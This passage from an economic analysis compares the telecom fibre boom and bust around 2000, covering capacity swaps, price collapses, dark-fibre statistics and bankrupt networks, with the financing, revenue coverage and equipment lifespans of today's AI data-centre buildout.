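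In *Thomas J. Casey, Dan J. Cohrs, and Joseph P. Perrone* (2005), the SEC found only that Global Crossing had violated reporting rules. The three executives named in the title paid $100,000 each without admitting or denying the allegations. Capacity swaps made demand look stronger than it was, which encouraged further building, but they don't explain the whole boom. Noam points out that investors in other countries were just as overoptimistic without fraudulent accounts to mislead them.

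### From falling prices to bankruptcy

According to Noam, the use of long-distance, data and wireless services kept growing at double-digit rates through the downturn. But falling prices hurt the carriers. The price of a long-distance circuit fell by 50–70% every year from 1998 to 2003. Once a cable is in place, carrying more data costs almost nothing, so a carrier with spare capacity gains from accepting almost any price, and several such carriers on the same route will keep undercutting one another.

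Internet traffic was about doubling each year in the late 1990s. If the price of carrying it halves, a carrier whose traffic doubles earns

2 × 0.5 = 1.0

times as much as before, so all that growth adds nothing to its income. If the price falls by 70%, it earns

2 × 0.3 = 0.6

times as much. Interest payments don't shrink in the same way. Take an imaginary carrier with an income of $500 million, running costs of $250 million and interest of $200 million. It can pay its lenders in the first year. After one year of 70% price cuts its income is $300 million, and if its running costs stay the same, only $50 million is left for interest.

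The carrier then misses a payment, and usually cannot borrow to cover it because its shares and bonds have already fallen. In bankruptcy, creditors are paid before shareholders, who often get nothing. The network keeps working, and a new owner who buys it for a fifth of what it cost to build can charge prices that would ruin a competitor still paying off its original debts, so one bankruptcy can cause another.

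Noam estimates that the US telecom industry lost more than $1 trillion of stock market value and over 180,000 jobs. Telecom shares worldwide lost about $4 trillion. Doms found that bondholders recovered little more than 20% of their money. These losses overlap, because some investors held both shares and bonds. Part of the stock market value had existed for only a year or two, so an investor who had bought in 1995 and held on lost much less than one who had bought in early 2000.

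Suppliers suffered even if they had lent cautiously. Cisco had $18.5 billion in cash and investments in July 2001, and its sales for the year were higher than in 2000. But it had stocked up on parts during the earlier shortage and promised to buy more. When orders suddenly fell, it wrote off $2.25 billion of excess inventory and announced about 6,000 job cuts. Lucent, which was financially weaker, lost its investment-grade credit rating, stopped paying a dividend on its ordinary shares, and recorded charges for the departure of about 39,000 employees, including 8,500 who retired voluntarily.

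Some insiders profited by selling their shares early. The Los Angeles Business Journal estimates that Gary Winnick, the founder of Global Crossing, made $860 million by selling shares before investors learned of the swaps. The SEC dropped its case against him in 2004. He agreed to pay $55 million to settle complaints from shareholders and from employees who had lost pension savings.

### How companies pay for AI data centres

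The companies building most of the AI data centres have large profits from other businesses. At first they paid for construction mainly from operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before it buys buildings and equipment. But in January 2026 Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS described a shift towards debt, including private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks). By late November, Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, found that outside money was helping to pay for construction and much of it was debt.

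Each source of money puts different people at risk.

| Source of money | Closest telecom equivalent | Who loses first if AI revenue disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | Building by established telephone companies | The builder's shareholders |
| Bonds and private credit | Bonds and bank loans of new carriers | The borrower's shareholders, then its lenders if it defaults |
| Leases | Long-term rental of network capacity | The tenant, then the landlord and its lenders if the tenant leaves or defaults |
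| Investment by a chip supplier | Loans from Lucent and Nortel | The customer's shareholders, including the supplier |
| Share sales by AI developers | Share sales by new carriers | The developers' shareholders |

Leases are the hardest to judge from outside. Meta's projects in Texas and Louisiana, for example, won't require it to pay rent until 2028 and 2029. A tenant may also promise to compensate the landlord if the building loses value, as Cisco did during the telecom boom. Investors paid for offices that Cisco leased, but Cisco guaranteed $1.53 billion of their value. A hyperscaler that gives such a guarantee carries much of the risk of owning a data centre without having borrowed the money to build it.

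The closest parallel to Lucent's loans is investment by chip companies in their customers. In 2025 Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would use Nvidia's chips. In a separate deal, OpenAI committed to buy chips from AMD and arranged to receive up to a tenth of the company. The newsletter article *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* quotes the hedge fund manager Doug Kass as saying that the industry was "buying its own revenue in circular fashion".

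Kass's description would fit a capacity swap better, because OpenAI has millions of users and the chips do work that some of them pay for. Buying shares in a customer also differs from lending to it, because shares don't have to be repaid and so can't force the customer into default. But the supplier can lose its whole investment, and in both cases some of its sales depend on its own money. The full $100 billion would equal about a third of Nvidia's annual data centre sales at the early 2026 rate, which *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) puts at $75.2 billion a quarter. That figure is only the announced maximum, however, and Nvidia planned to invest in stages.

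AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also raise money by selling shares to private investors. Private investment in US AI companies reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited by Wang and Chen. A few companies account for much of the total value of private AI firms. Their shares rarely trade, so outsiders have little evidence of what these companies are worth.

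Wang and Chen explain how to think about such prices. They divide the price of an asset into two parts:

price = fundamental value + bubble

Fundamental value is what the expected future profits are worth today. The bubble is whatever investors pay on top because they expect to sell to someone else for more. Even a rational investor will hold an overpriced share if the bubble is expected to grow fast enough. Suppose investors require a 10% return, the bubble part of a share is worth $100, and there is a 20% chance each year that it vanishes. If it survives the first year, it has to be worth $137.50, since 0.8 × $137.50 = $110. Such a bubble would grow faster and faster relative to profits until it burst. Nobody can observe fundamental value, so a fast-rising price may just as well reflect better prospects. Wang and Chen concluded in May 2026 that there were bubbles in parts of the AI market,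 including among some private AI developers and speculative data centre projects, but that the earnings of the largest public companies supported much of their value.

### Whether revenue covers the cost

Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue is 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. By this measure AI is doing much better than past booms that ended in busts, when companies built ahead of paying customers. The estimate covers only data centres that are already running, however. To cover the ones that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue would have to grow 64% a year. If today's yearly cost is 100, revenue is 143, and after two years of such growth it would be

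143 × 1.64² ≈ 385

so the yearly cost is set to almost quadruple. If revenue grew 40% a year instead, it would reach 280 and cover only 73% of the cost. Growth of 64% is possible. Google's cloud revenue rose 82% in the year to mid-2026, but the whole industry would have to sustain a similar pace for two years.

The 143% also depends on how long accelerators are assumed to last, since a shorter life raises the yearly cost. A more serious problem is that infrastructure revenue includes what AI developers pay to rent computing, and some of that money comes from their investors. Lucent's sales in 2000 were also real, but they stopped when its customers could no longer raise money. A better test would count only what businesses and consumers pay for AI services, but much of that data is private.

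### Does it help that the buyers are profitable?

The best reason to expect a milder bust is that the largest buyers could survive one. A new carrier in 2000 had nothing except its network, so it defaulted when the network earned too little. If Amazon or Microsoft builds a data centre that stays half empty, its profits fall, but it can still pay its bondholders from its other businesses. It also doesn't need to sell the building at a fifth of its cost, which would lower everyone else's prices. A bust can be much worse when builders rely on debt. EconoFact describes how US railroads borrowed heavily until investors would buy no more of their bonds, and how the resulting bankruptcies brought down one of the largest banks in New York and led to the panic of 1873.

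Sceptics reply that this protection covers less of the industry every year. Borrowing is rising, and some of the borrowers are data centre developers and AI start-ups with no other profitable business. The industry also depends on a few companies, which makes the spending more striking to the financial historian Liaquat Ahamed, writing in Fortune (2026). In 2001, about 50 large carriers made 70% of the world's purchases of telecom equipment and services, by Lucent's estimate. Today a chip supplier can lose a large part of its sales if four or five companies change their plans.

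The two sides are partly concerned with losses to different groups. Rich buyers are safer for their lenders, but their wealth does little to protect suppliers. It may even put suppliers at more risk, because a healthy company can cut its orders quickly without going through bankruptcy. Warren and Gildea note that companies can still cancel chips they have ordered but not received. Such cancellations would hurt Nvidia and its suppliers much as Cisco was hurt in 2001. The most exposed lenders are probably those that finance a single data centre for a single AI developer, since repayment depends on a tenant that itself depends on new investment.

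### How often building booms end in a bust

Gildea looked at nearly 800 technologies from the past three centuries and identified about 200 booms that required large-scale physical construction. Warren and Gildea report that three in four ended in a bust, with share prices falling by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. The busts include British bicycle makers in the 1890s and US nuclear power in the 1970s. Warren and Gildea think AI shares two traits with the booms that ended in busts: investors can buy shares in companies devoted entirely to the technology, and outsiders are paying for much of the construction.

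An earlier study found a similar figure, with bubbles in 37 of 51 innovations (73%) of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, according to *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust*. This is only weak confirmation, because a bubble in share prices differs from a bust in construction, and any two lists of major technologies are likely to share many cases.

There are several reasons not to read Gildea's result as a 75% chance that AI will crash. The rate depends on which episodes count as booms, and people are more likely to remember an investment wave as a boom if it collapsed, which would make busts look too common. The 200 cases are also not independent, since one financial panic can end several booms at once. Probably very few of them had builders as profitable as today's hyperscalers, so the average may be a poor guide to the AI boom.

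Even with a reliable figure, investors would not know when to sell. Wang and Chen cite research by Robin Greenwood and colleagues, who found that after a sharp rise in an industry's share prices, a crash becomes more likely but average returns are not necessarily lower. Some industries keep rising long enough to make up for the ones that crash.

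## Whether too much fibre was built

By 2002, most investors believed that telecom companies had buried far more fibre than the United States could use. Financial analysts said that carriers were using only 3% of their capacity and that 95% of their fibre was unlit, or "dark". Fibre makers replied that the country was about to run short. No shortage came, and carriers had built too many long-distance networks. But the fibre makers were right that the percentages were misleading, and the 95% figure greatly exaggerates the waste.

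### What the percentages measured

The 3% came from the investment bank Merrill Lynch, which estimated in March 2001 how much of the country's available capacity was carrying traffic on average. In Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001), two of the bank's analysts explained that the figure did not account for the capacity that carriers reserve in case a cable breaks, which one of them put at about 40% of a typical network. It also averaged busy and quiet hours, although carriers have to build for the busiest. Even between 1985 and 1990, average use had been only about 15%.

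The claim that only 5% of fibre was lit was probably a misunderstanding. Hardy (2002) suggests in *Is too much fiber not enough?* that people confused the share of strands lit with the share of capacity in use, which Merrill Lynch put at 3%, so a guess of 5% sounded reasonable. Merrill Lynch estimated that carriers had lit 35% of their fibre.

| What was counted | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
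| Strands lit by AT&T, WorldCom and Sprint | 1996 | 53%, 69% and 80% | Kraushaar |
| Strands lit by Qwest, then a new builder | 1996 | 5.5% | Kraushaar |
| Strands lit by all US carriers | 2001 | 35% | Hardy |
| Strands lit between 12 large US cities | 2001 | 20% | Channel Futures |
| Strands lit | About 2003 | 10% | Laser Focus World |
| Average use of capacity, without reserves | 2001 | 3% | Lightwave |
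| Average use of capacity, with reserves | 2002 | 10.7% | Hardy |

Kraushaar's *Fiber Deployment Update*, a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) survey, shows that in 1996, before the boom, established carriers were using most of their strands, while a new network started out almost entirely dark. Because so much of the country's fibre was new in 2001, the lit share would have been low even if every carrier had planned sensibly. Estimates for the years after the boom differ widely, partly because carriers kept their figures secret.

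The most dramatic figures come from comparing traffic with what the fibre could carry if every strand had the best equipment on sale. According to Laser Focus World, the research firm TeleGeography estimated that carriers had lit 10% of their strands and were using only 10% of the available channels, or wavelengths of light, on those strands, which is 1% of potential capacity. But potential capacity rises whenever the equipment improves, even if nobody lays more cable. Doms reports that the best systems sent eight channels down a strand in 1996 and 160 in 2000. A strand that used eight channels in both years would therefore have gone from using 100% of its potential capacity to using 5%.

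### What falling prices showed

Prices are better evidence of a glut. *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* (Mark, 2002) reports that leasing a 155-megabit-per-second circuit between New York and Los Angeles cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 and under $150,000 by early 2002. *Beyond the Turmoil* (Gerena) gives $590,000 for 2001 and $194,000 for 2002. By either 2002 figure, the price fell by about 90% in two years. Both sets of figures come from TeleGeography, which also found that one carrier might charge four times as much as another for the same circuit, so a single market price is only approximate.

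Cheaper equipment explains some of that fall, since carriers could send far more data down each strand. It can't explain the whole fall, because TeleGeography judged that prices were already at or below cost. One of its analysts said sellers were setting prices out of fear of bankruptcy.

The collapse also came late enough to surprise people. In July 2000, the FCC economist Galbi found in *Growth in the "New Economy"* that the average price of the bandwidth Americans were using had fallen little since 1995. That average probably included many older contracts, which would have hidden the cuts carriers were already making on new long-distance leases.

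The best evidence against a glut came from the consultancy TeleChoice, which studied individual routes in 2001. On 14 of the 22 main routes between large cities, peak demand was at least 70% of the lit fibre's capacity, the level at which carriers usually add more. Compound Semiconductor's *Debate rages over fiber glut* notes that Williams, one of the big fibre owners, paid for part of the study. The finding is still plausible because it concerns only lit fibre, and a carrier that ran short could light another strand in the same cable. TeleChoice itself counted 80% of the fibre between those cities as dark, according to Channel Futures (2001), although it thought carriers might use it up by 2004.

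TeleChoice found significant oversupply on three routes: New York–Chicago, Denver–Los Angeles and Los Angeles–San Francisco. A circuit from New York to Los Angeles may well have run over two of them, so its price, the most quoted of the bust, may come from an unusually oversupplied part of the network. But TeleGeography found prices between major cities in the United States and Europe had generally fallen about 70% a year for three years.

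The fibre maker OFS Fitel predicted in March 2002 that a shortage would begin that winter. It took Merrill Lynch's latest figure for average use, 10.7%, and assumed that traffic at its peak was ten times the average:

10.7% × 10 = 107% of capacity

Merrill Lynch thought the peak was only five or six times the average, which gives 54–64%, still below the level at which carriers add capacity. The president of the industry's trade association warned that some people would pick up the phone and hear no dial tone. But capacity between big cities was still plentiful in about 2003, and by then companies had almost stopped announcing new undersea cables.

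### Why carriers buried strands they didn't need

Most of the cost of a new fibre route is getting permission to use the land and digging the trench. Kraushaar suggested estimating the investment in a route at $65,000 a mile. The glass itself is cheap by comparison, so carriers laid cables with up to 432 strands and left empty ducts alongside for later use.

Suppose extra strands add $6,500 a mile to a route, and digging a second trench later would cost $65,000 a mile. Ignoring interest, the extra strands are worth buying if there is more than a one in ten chance that the carrier will need them. A carrier that buys them on every such route will have a lot of dark fibre but will still save money on average. The lasers, amplifiers and electronics that light the fibre are expensive, but carriers can buy them in stages as customers arrive.

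For this reason dark fibre is a poor comparison for idle AI chips. Chips are among the most expensive parts of a data centre, and their owners have to buy them before they can sell any computing, so much more of the money is at risk if they stand idle. A dark strand is more like a spare plot of land or an oversized power connection.

Counting strands also makes the glut look more widespread than it was. At the end of 2001, long-distance systems contained only 23% of US fibre by strand length. Most of the rest was in local networks, where overbuilding was milder. A TeleGeography study, covered in Light Reading's *Metro fiber glut smaller than oversupply in long-haul transport* (2002), found that networks within the six most competitive US city markets had lit only half as much capacity as the long-distance lines passing through them. City carriers had also lit a larger share of their strands.

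City networks still had far more capacity than their customers were using. Business internet connections in the six markets totalled less than 4 gigabits per second, under 5% of the lit capacity within the cities and under 3% of the lit long-distance capacity. Part of the problem was the last stretch of line to the customer. Few buildings had their own fibre, and a home with a dial-up modem could not use much more data however cheap the long-distance network became.

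### Mistaken forecasts and a race to build

If changes in technology and regulation made the market as hard to forecast as Couper and colleagues argue, companies could have made enormous investment mistakes without a speculative bubble. Experts disagreed even after the crash. At a 2002 conference, the fibre maker Corning showed about ten forecasts of bandwidth growth, ranging from 53% to 150% a year. Over three years, the lowest implies 1.53³ ≈ 3.6 times as much traffic and the highest 2.5³ ≈ 15.6 times as much. Two carriers that relied on different respectable forecasts could therefore have built networks that differed in size by a factor of about four.

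Uncertainty doesn't explain why the industry as a whole built too much rather than too little. Perhaps the most optimistic companies built the most, which would lead to too much cable even if other companies were too cautious. But a good estimate of traffic growth had been public since October 1998, and telecom spending rose for another two years. Lawrence Gasman, a telecom consultant, recalls that clients thought his firm's 1998 forecasts were far too pessimistic, even though the firm expected North American carriers to more than double their spending on internet equipment by 2003. Couper and colleagues explain how forecasts could be so wrong, but they don't explain why people preferred the inaccurate ones.

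The economist Shane Greenstein, whom Gerena interviewed, thought the main problem was that several companies, without coordinating, made large investments at once for the same expected customers. Doms describes the incentives behind this. A network that reaches twenty cities is worth more than two separate networks that reach ten each, so any company that decides to build will build a large one. If the first to finish is likely to win the most customers, every company will also hurry to finish its network.

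A race like this can produce too much fibre even if everyone forecasts total demand correctly. If ten companies each build enough for a quarter of the market, they will together build two and a half times what it needs. Doms counts four companies with nationwide fibre networks in 1990 and ten in 2000. In 1990 about five long-distance carriers served each of Chicago, Minneapolis, Kansas City and St. Louis. At the end of the boom, Chicago and Minneapolis each had twenty, Kansas City had fifteen and St. Louis had fourteen.

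Noam is more pessimistic and thinks booms and busts may become a normal condition of the telecom industry. If so, correcting one bad forecast would not prevent the next bust. The following years don't clearly support this view, at least for fibre. According to Communications of the ACM, companies laid comparatively little new cable for most of a decade after the crash.

### One cable, several networks

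Part of the apparent overbuilding was double counting. Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, used company filings, press releases and network maps to separate the routes each national carrier owned from those it shared. Carriers shared most of these routes through indefeasible rights of use (IRUs), long-term contracts that they often swapped. When Qwest sold another carrier the right to use a fibre strand between two cities, both companies could show the route on their maps even though the fibre ran through a single trench.

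| National long-distance networks | 1996 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Route miles, owned and shared | 104,444 | 396,125 |
| Route miles owned | 100,943 | 210,516 |
| Equivalent number of equal-sized carriers, by all miles | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| Equivalent number of equal-sized carriers, by owned miles | 3.9 | 8.1 |
| Revenue per mile, all miles (1990 = 1) | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Revenue per owned mile (1990 = 1) | 1.08 | 0.66 |

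On carriers' maps, the national networks appeared to have almost quadrupled in five years, but the routes that carriers owned had only doubled. Some "national" carriers owned almost none of their routes. XO had 16,000 route miles and owned none of them. EPIK, an offshoot of a Florida railway, grew to 11,500 route miles in 2000, of which it owned 894. A year later it had given up its shared routes and withdrawn to Florida.

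EPIK's retreat illustrates a difference between telecom carriers and nineteenth-century railroads. A bankrupt railroad's tracks had no other use, so the line usually came back with less debt and competed as before, whereas a carrier that had only contracts could disappear. Hogendorn concludes that the excess was in swaps and leases, not in physical routes.

Hogendorn also tested for preemption, in which companies expand early to discourage rivals from doing so. If carriers were doing this, their decisions to expand should depend on demand and what rivals were building, not on their own market share. That pattern fitted total mileage fairly well but owned mileage badly, and the abstract of a revised version reports no evidence of strategic overbuilding in owned mileage. The study, which *Telecommunications Policy* published in 2011, uses only about a hundred yearly observations of individual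 carriers.

The evidence that companies did not lay too much fibre is weaker than Hogendorn's conclusion suggests. Companies can overbuild because they expect too many customers, even if they aren't trying to discourage competitors. The table also shows that revenue per owned mile fell by 39% in five years. This probably understates the problem, because the revenue figures cover the whole US telecom industry, including local calls and mobile phones. Hogendorn also acknowledges that eight equal-sized owners is a lot for such an expensive kind of network.

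The study is more convincing about prices. A price war requires many sellers, but they don't all need their own cables. A few builders created more than a dozen competitors by selling IRUs to one another, and these competitors drove prices below what any of them needed to repay its debts.

### Regulators and executives

*Who Killed Telecom?* (Gasman 2005), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, puts most of the blame for the telecom collapse on the FCC. When the commission carried out the Telecommunications Act of 1996, it gave new companies cheap access to the established companies' networks. Gasman argues that it treated the number of competitors as a measure of success, and that the market became overcrowded and collapsed as a result.

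This explanation fits the new local carriers, which depended on that access and cut their capital spending by nearly 80% between 2000 and 2002. It fits the long-distance fibre builders less well, and Doms found that their spending rose and fell even more than the local carriers' did. Cheap access to local lines may have encouraged them to expect more traffic, but no rule required so many companies to build national networks. Gasman also dates the start of the boom to a few years before the Act, and so has to assume that companies were already acting in expectation of it.

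Gasman argues more convincingly that dishonest executives were not to blame for everything. Several of the most notorious were new to the industry. Bernie Ebbers of WorldCom had run hotels, and Gary Winnick of Global Crossing came from the junk bond business. Gasman doubts that such people could have fooled a 130-year-old industry full of experienced engineers, especially as more accurate traffic figures were available. But many of the engineers knew better and said nothing, and the executives only had to persuade investors, which they did for several years.

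### How much investment a model could explain

Fibre was a small part of what US businesses spent on information technology (IT). To find out whether they had overspent more generally, Doms compared actual investment with the predictions of the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. The model starts from the user cost of capital, which is what it costs to use an asset for a year:

user cost = price × (interest rate + depreciation rate − rate of price change)

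Depreciation here means the value an asset loses through age alone. Take a $1,000 computer, and suppose that interest is 5%, depreciation is 10%, and computer prices fall 20% a year. The last term is then minus a negative number, so it adds to the cost:

$1,000 × (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20) = $350

The owner loses $200 of that simply because new computers have become cheaper. But next year the same computer sells for $800, and using it for a year costs

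$800 × (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20) = $280

A steady fall in prices makes each year's computers cheaper to use than the last. Doms found that the user cost of IT fell more than 7% a year in the late 1990s, while the user cost of other equipment rose slightly from 1990 to 2003. Companies therefore had good reason to buy more computers and less other equipment, and the model estimates how many more computers.

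| Growth in real IT investment | Model | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–1998, yearly average | 24.4% | 25.2% |
| 1999 | 14.7% | 20.5% |
| 2001 | 7.9% | −7.8% |

The model explained almost all investment up to 1998, when the actual figure was only about 6% higher than predicted. It then missed much of the surge in 1999 and all of the fall in 2001, and its errors were large compared with those for other types of equipment. The official data were also uncertain. A revision at the end of 2003 considerably reduced the measured fall for 2001, and Doms could not yet say whether the model would fit the new figures better.

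Telecom companies seem to account for much of the gap. Their capital spending more than doubled between 1995 and 2000 and then collapsed. Doms estimates that they were responsible for most of the increase in US IT spending in 2000, $22 billion of the decrease in 2001, and nearly all of the further decrease in 2002.

Doms's estimate for 2001 assumes that telecom companies cut their capital spending by 20%. Company accounts showed a cut of 25%, but the Census Bureau's survey showed only 7%. Reducing the estimate in proportion to the Census figure would lower telecom's share of the fall in IT spending from more than two-thirds to roughly a quarter. Doms had good reasons to distrust the survey, including the number of bankruptcies and the collapse in equipment makers' sales, but telecom's share is still much less certain than the two-thirds figure suggests.

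The other possible causes were less important. Doms estimated, using rough assumptions about how much equipment dot-com companies bought, that they accounted for between 7% and 13% of the fall in IT spending from 2000 to 2002. "Y2K" repairs, meant to stop old software from failing on 1 January 2000, cost about $8 billion in 1998, when businesses spent $305 billion on hardware and software. In the late 1990s, companies may also have replaced their personal computers sooner than usual, because new software needed faster machines, and then kept the new ones for longer. Doms found this plausible but could not measure it.

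### Investors' losses and wasted resources

A network can be worth having even if its investors are ruined. When the yearly price of the New York–Los Angeles circuit falls from $1.8 million to $150,000, an existing customer saves $1.65 million a year and the carrier loses the same amount in revenue. The country is no poorer, and it gains if the lower price attracts customers who could not have afforded the old one. US LEC, a local carrier in North Carolina, expanded its 11-state network by leasing capacity cheaply after the crash.

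The country's real loss from overbuilding is the work and materials that went into cables nobody needed. Doms reports that US fibre routes grew from 143,000 miles in 1996 to 320,000 in 2000. At Kraushaar's $65,000 a mile, digging the additional 177,000 miles would have cost very roughly $11.5 billion. The true figure was probably much higher, because Kraushaar's rule dates from before the boom, when carriers laid fewer strands and ducts. But even five times as much would be less than 6% of the industry's lost stock market value, which Noam put at more than $1 trillion and the FCC's chairman, quoted by Gasman, put at $2 trillion. Most of that value had never been spent on anything. Some of the new routes were useful, so not all of the digging was wasted. The waste also included switches, offices and years of skilled work at companies that failed, and nobody has a good estimate for those.

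Doms tested for overinvestment in IT as a whole by looking at total factor productivity (TFP), which widespread waste should have reduced. Instead, TFP growth increased. Most of the increase came from outside the industries that make IT, and heavy users of IT, such as finance and retail companies, did particularly well. It is therefore hard to believe that businesses in general had wasted their money.

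How much waste the test could detect depends on its size. Suppose a quarter of the $401.6 billion that businesses spent on IT in 2000 was useless. To be worth buying, equipment with a user cost of 35% has to produce $35 a year for every $100 invested. The lost output would be

$401.6 billion × 0.25 × 0.35 ≈ $35 billion a year

or about 0.3% of GDP. That might go unnoticed in a single year, but the same mistake repeated for several years would be hard to hide. For telecom the test is nearly useless. The industry's capital spending in 2000 was $74 billion higher than in 1995. If all of that increase was wasted, and would otherwise have earned 15% a year, the loss would be $11 billion, or 0.1% of GDP.

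Timing also weakens Doms's argument. If companies need several years to learn how to use new technology, as Basu and colleagues argued, the strong productivity growth of 2001–2003 is evidence that the computers bought in the mid-1990s were a good investment. It is little evidence about those bought in 1999 and 2000, when spending exceeded the model's prediction by the most, and Doms was writing in 2004, too early to judge them.

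Wasted AI spending would be no easier to detect in national productivity figures. If a quarter of the roughly $730 billion that the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026 proved useless, the same calculation with a 35% user cost would give a loss of about $64 billion a year. That is 0.2% of US GDP, which is smaller than some revisions to a single quarter's growth.

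## What became of the networks and how long AI equipment lasts

The fibre that carriers laid too early outlasted the companies that paid for it. New owners bought the bankrupt networks for a fraction of their cost and kept them running, and some writers conclude that a bubble can be worthwhile because of what it leaves behind. Fibre fits that argument unusually well because it lasts for decades and costs little to leave in the ground. By contrast, most of the money spent on an AI data centre goes on equipment that its owner expects to replace within about six years.

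### Two networks after bankruptcy

Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion in debts and $22.4 billion in assets on paper, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Crossing Purchase Effort Dies*. Light Reading's *Global Crossing Moves Along* gives an estimate, based on company filings, of nearly $4 billion for building the network. The true cost may be higher, because the Los Angeles Times reports that the company spent most of its money on the network.

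Two Asian companies, Hutchison Whampoa and Singapore Technologies Telemedia, first offered about $750 million for 79% of the business. The creditors turned this down. An auction then attracted only three credible bids, and in August 2002 the same two companies agreed to pay $250 million for 61.5%, as CBS News reported in *Global Crossing Settles For Less*. At that price all the shares together were worth

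$250 million ÷ 0.615 ≈ $407 million

Adding $200 million of notes that the company still had to repay gives about $600 million, or 15% of the estimated construction cost.

Global Crossing's creditors did even worse than most telecom bondholders, who got back little more than 20% of their money. According to CRN's *Bankrupt Global Crossing Being Sold For $250 Million*, the creditors were due $300 million in cash, $200 million in notes, and 38.5% of the shares. With the shares valued at the sale price, that comes to about $657 million, or 5% of what the company owed, while shareholders got nothing.

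Singapore Technologies Telemedia completed the purchase of Global Crossing alone in December 2003. Global Crossing still had 75,000 customers, according to ST Telemedia. Level 3, the fibre company whose head had predicted a shortage in 2000, bought it in 2011 for about $3 billion, including its debts. Even then, nine years after the bankruptcy, the price was less than the network had cost to build.

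Metromedia Fiber Network, which leased fibre within and between large cities, recovered better. Verizon invested nearly $1.7 billion in its shares and bonds in 2000, two years before Metromedia went bankrupt. It emerged from bankruptcy in 2003 as AboveNet, and by 2011 it was earning $72 million on revenue of $472 million from customers such as banks, law firms and hospitals. Zayo, another network owner, bought it in 2012 for $2.2 billion. Most of the gain from the recovery went to people who had bought or received shares after the bankruptcy, but the old and new owners overlapped. John Kluge, who had financed the company before it failed, was one of its largest shareholders afterwards.

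### How long the spare fibre lasted

The glut had no single end date, because one route can fill up while another stays empty. Fierce Network's *Will data centers follow fiber as the new tech 'glut'?* reports that by 2002 only 2.7% of recently laid fibre was in use. That figure may repeat the old confusion between strands and capacity, because it is so close to Merrill Lynch's figure that average traffic used 3% of capacity. The 10% of strands lit in about 2003 is a better starting point.

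Suppose that traffic then grew 60% a year, and that better equipment raised the capacity of each strand by 28% a year. The number of strands in use would have grown by

1.60 ÷ 1.28 = 1.25

or 25% a year, and carriers would have needed a little over ten years to light them all. These growth rates are only illustrative, but the result fits what companies did: they laid comparatively little new cable for most of a decade after the crash.

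The evidence that cheap bandwidth led to new services is mostly timing and arithmetic. If the New York–Los Angeles circuit that cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 had carried 155 one-megabit video streams around the clock, each viewer would have cost $1.33 an hour. At the early 2002 price, the same hour would have cost 11 cents. YouTube opened in 2005 and Netflix began streaming in 2007, and neither could have covered $1.33 an hour from advertising or a cheap monthly subscription.

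But the glut accounts for only part of that fall in price. Better equipment would have made bandwidth cheaper anyway, and video companies stored copies of popular films near their viewers, so most streams never crossed the country. Viewers also needed fast home connections, which telephone and cable companies had to build separately. The glut probably made online video arrive sooner, but it is hard to say whether by one year or five.

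The buyers of bankrupt networks competed with one another, so they passed much of their savings on to their customers. Internet companies paid less to send data, and their users got cheap or free services. Those users may well have gained the most in money terms, even though they bought no fibre themselves.

### The case for useful bubbles

Two books make a general argument from this kind of story. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez finds the same pattern in every major technology since the Industrial Revolution. During an "installation" period, investors chasing quick gains pay for far more infrastructure than cautious companies would build. After a crash, ordinary businesses put that infrastructure to use in a "deployment" period. Her theory also requires new regulation and institutions before the benefits can spread, a condition that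 people who cite it often leave out. The journalist Daniel Gross made a more cheerful version of the argument in *Pop! Why Bubbles Are Great for the Economy* (2007), with telegraph lines, railroads and fibre among his examples.

The usual objection is that the money had other uses. If investors could have earned 8% a year elsewhere, a network that stands empty for five years has to be worth

1.08⁵ ≈ 1.47

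times its cost when customers arrive, simply to make up for the wait. After ten years it has to be worth 2.16 times its cost. Global Crossing's network was worth less than its construction cost even in 2011. The gains to users could still have made up the difference, but Gross would need to show that they did, and the fact that people eventually used the fibre is not enough.

Later success also doesn't show that the timing was right. The fair comparison is with a hypothetical country where carriers laid the same cables gradually, as customers appeared, using better equipment and without a wave of bankruptcies. That country might have got YouTube a little later. Gross's best reply is that it might also have had fewer competitors and higher prices, since carriers that expect to repay their debts do not sell below cost. More competition and lower prices are real advantages of overbuilding, but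 they last only until the spare capacity is used up.

The argument also depends on which assets people remember, because even in telecom only part of the network lasted. Trenches, ducts and optical fiber were still useful ten years later, but much of the switching and transmission equipment that carriers bought in 1999 was not, because newer models did the same work far more cheaply.

### What an AI data centre is made of

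The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported in June 2026 that equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre. The table applies that share to computing and networking equipment, on the assumption that this is what the site meant. The split within each group and the lifespans of the building and power connection are illustrative.

| Part of the data centre | Share of cost | Service life |
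|---|---|---|
| Land and building | 15% | 30 years for the building; land does not wear out |
| Power connection and cooling | 18% | 20 years |
| Networking equipment | 12% | 5–6 years |
| Accelerators and other servers | 55% | 5–6 years |

The investment manager Chris Brightman pointed out in Fortune (2026) that rail tracks and steel mills lasted 40 to 45 years. A fibre route is more like a railway than a data centre, because most of its cost goes into digging the trench. In a data centre, only about a third of the money goes to things that will outlast the first set of chips.

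That third could still be valuable. Companies that built sites for mining cryptocurrency are now converting them to supply computing to other customers, and Fierce Network reports that their main advantage over established data centres is better access to electricity. Their mining chips are of little use for AI, but they can still use their grid connections. If AI data centres fail, their grid connections may also be worth more than anything else on the site, especially while utilities take years to provide new ones.

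However, Rajgopal (2026) notes in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that new chips can require different power supplies, cooling or even buildings. The building and cooling system may therefore become outdated before the end of the service lives in the table, even if the roof and walls are still sound.

### How long companies say their servers last

Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over the years a company expects to use it. In Rajgopal's example, a company buys a chip for $40,000. If it expects to use the chip for four years, it records a cost of $10,000 a year. If it assumes eight years, the yearly cost halves and profits rise, although the chip and the cash spent on it are the same.

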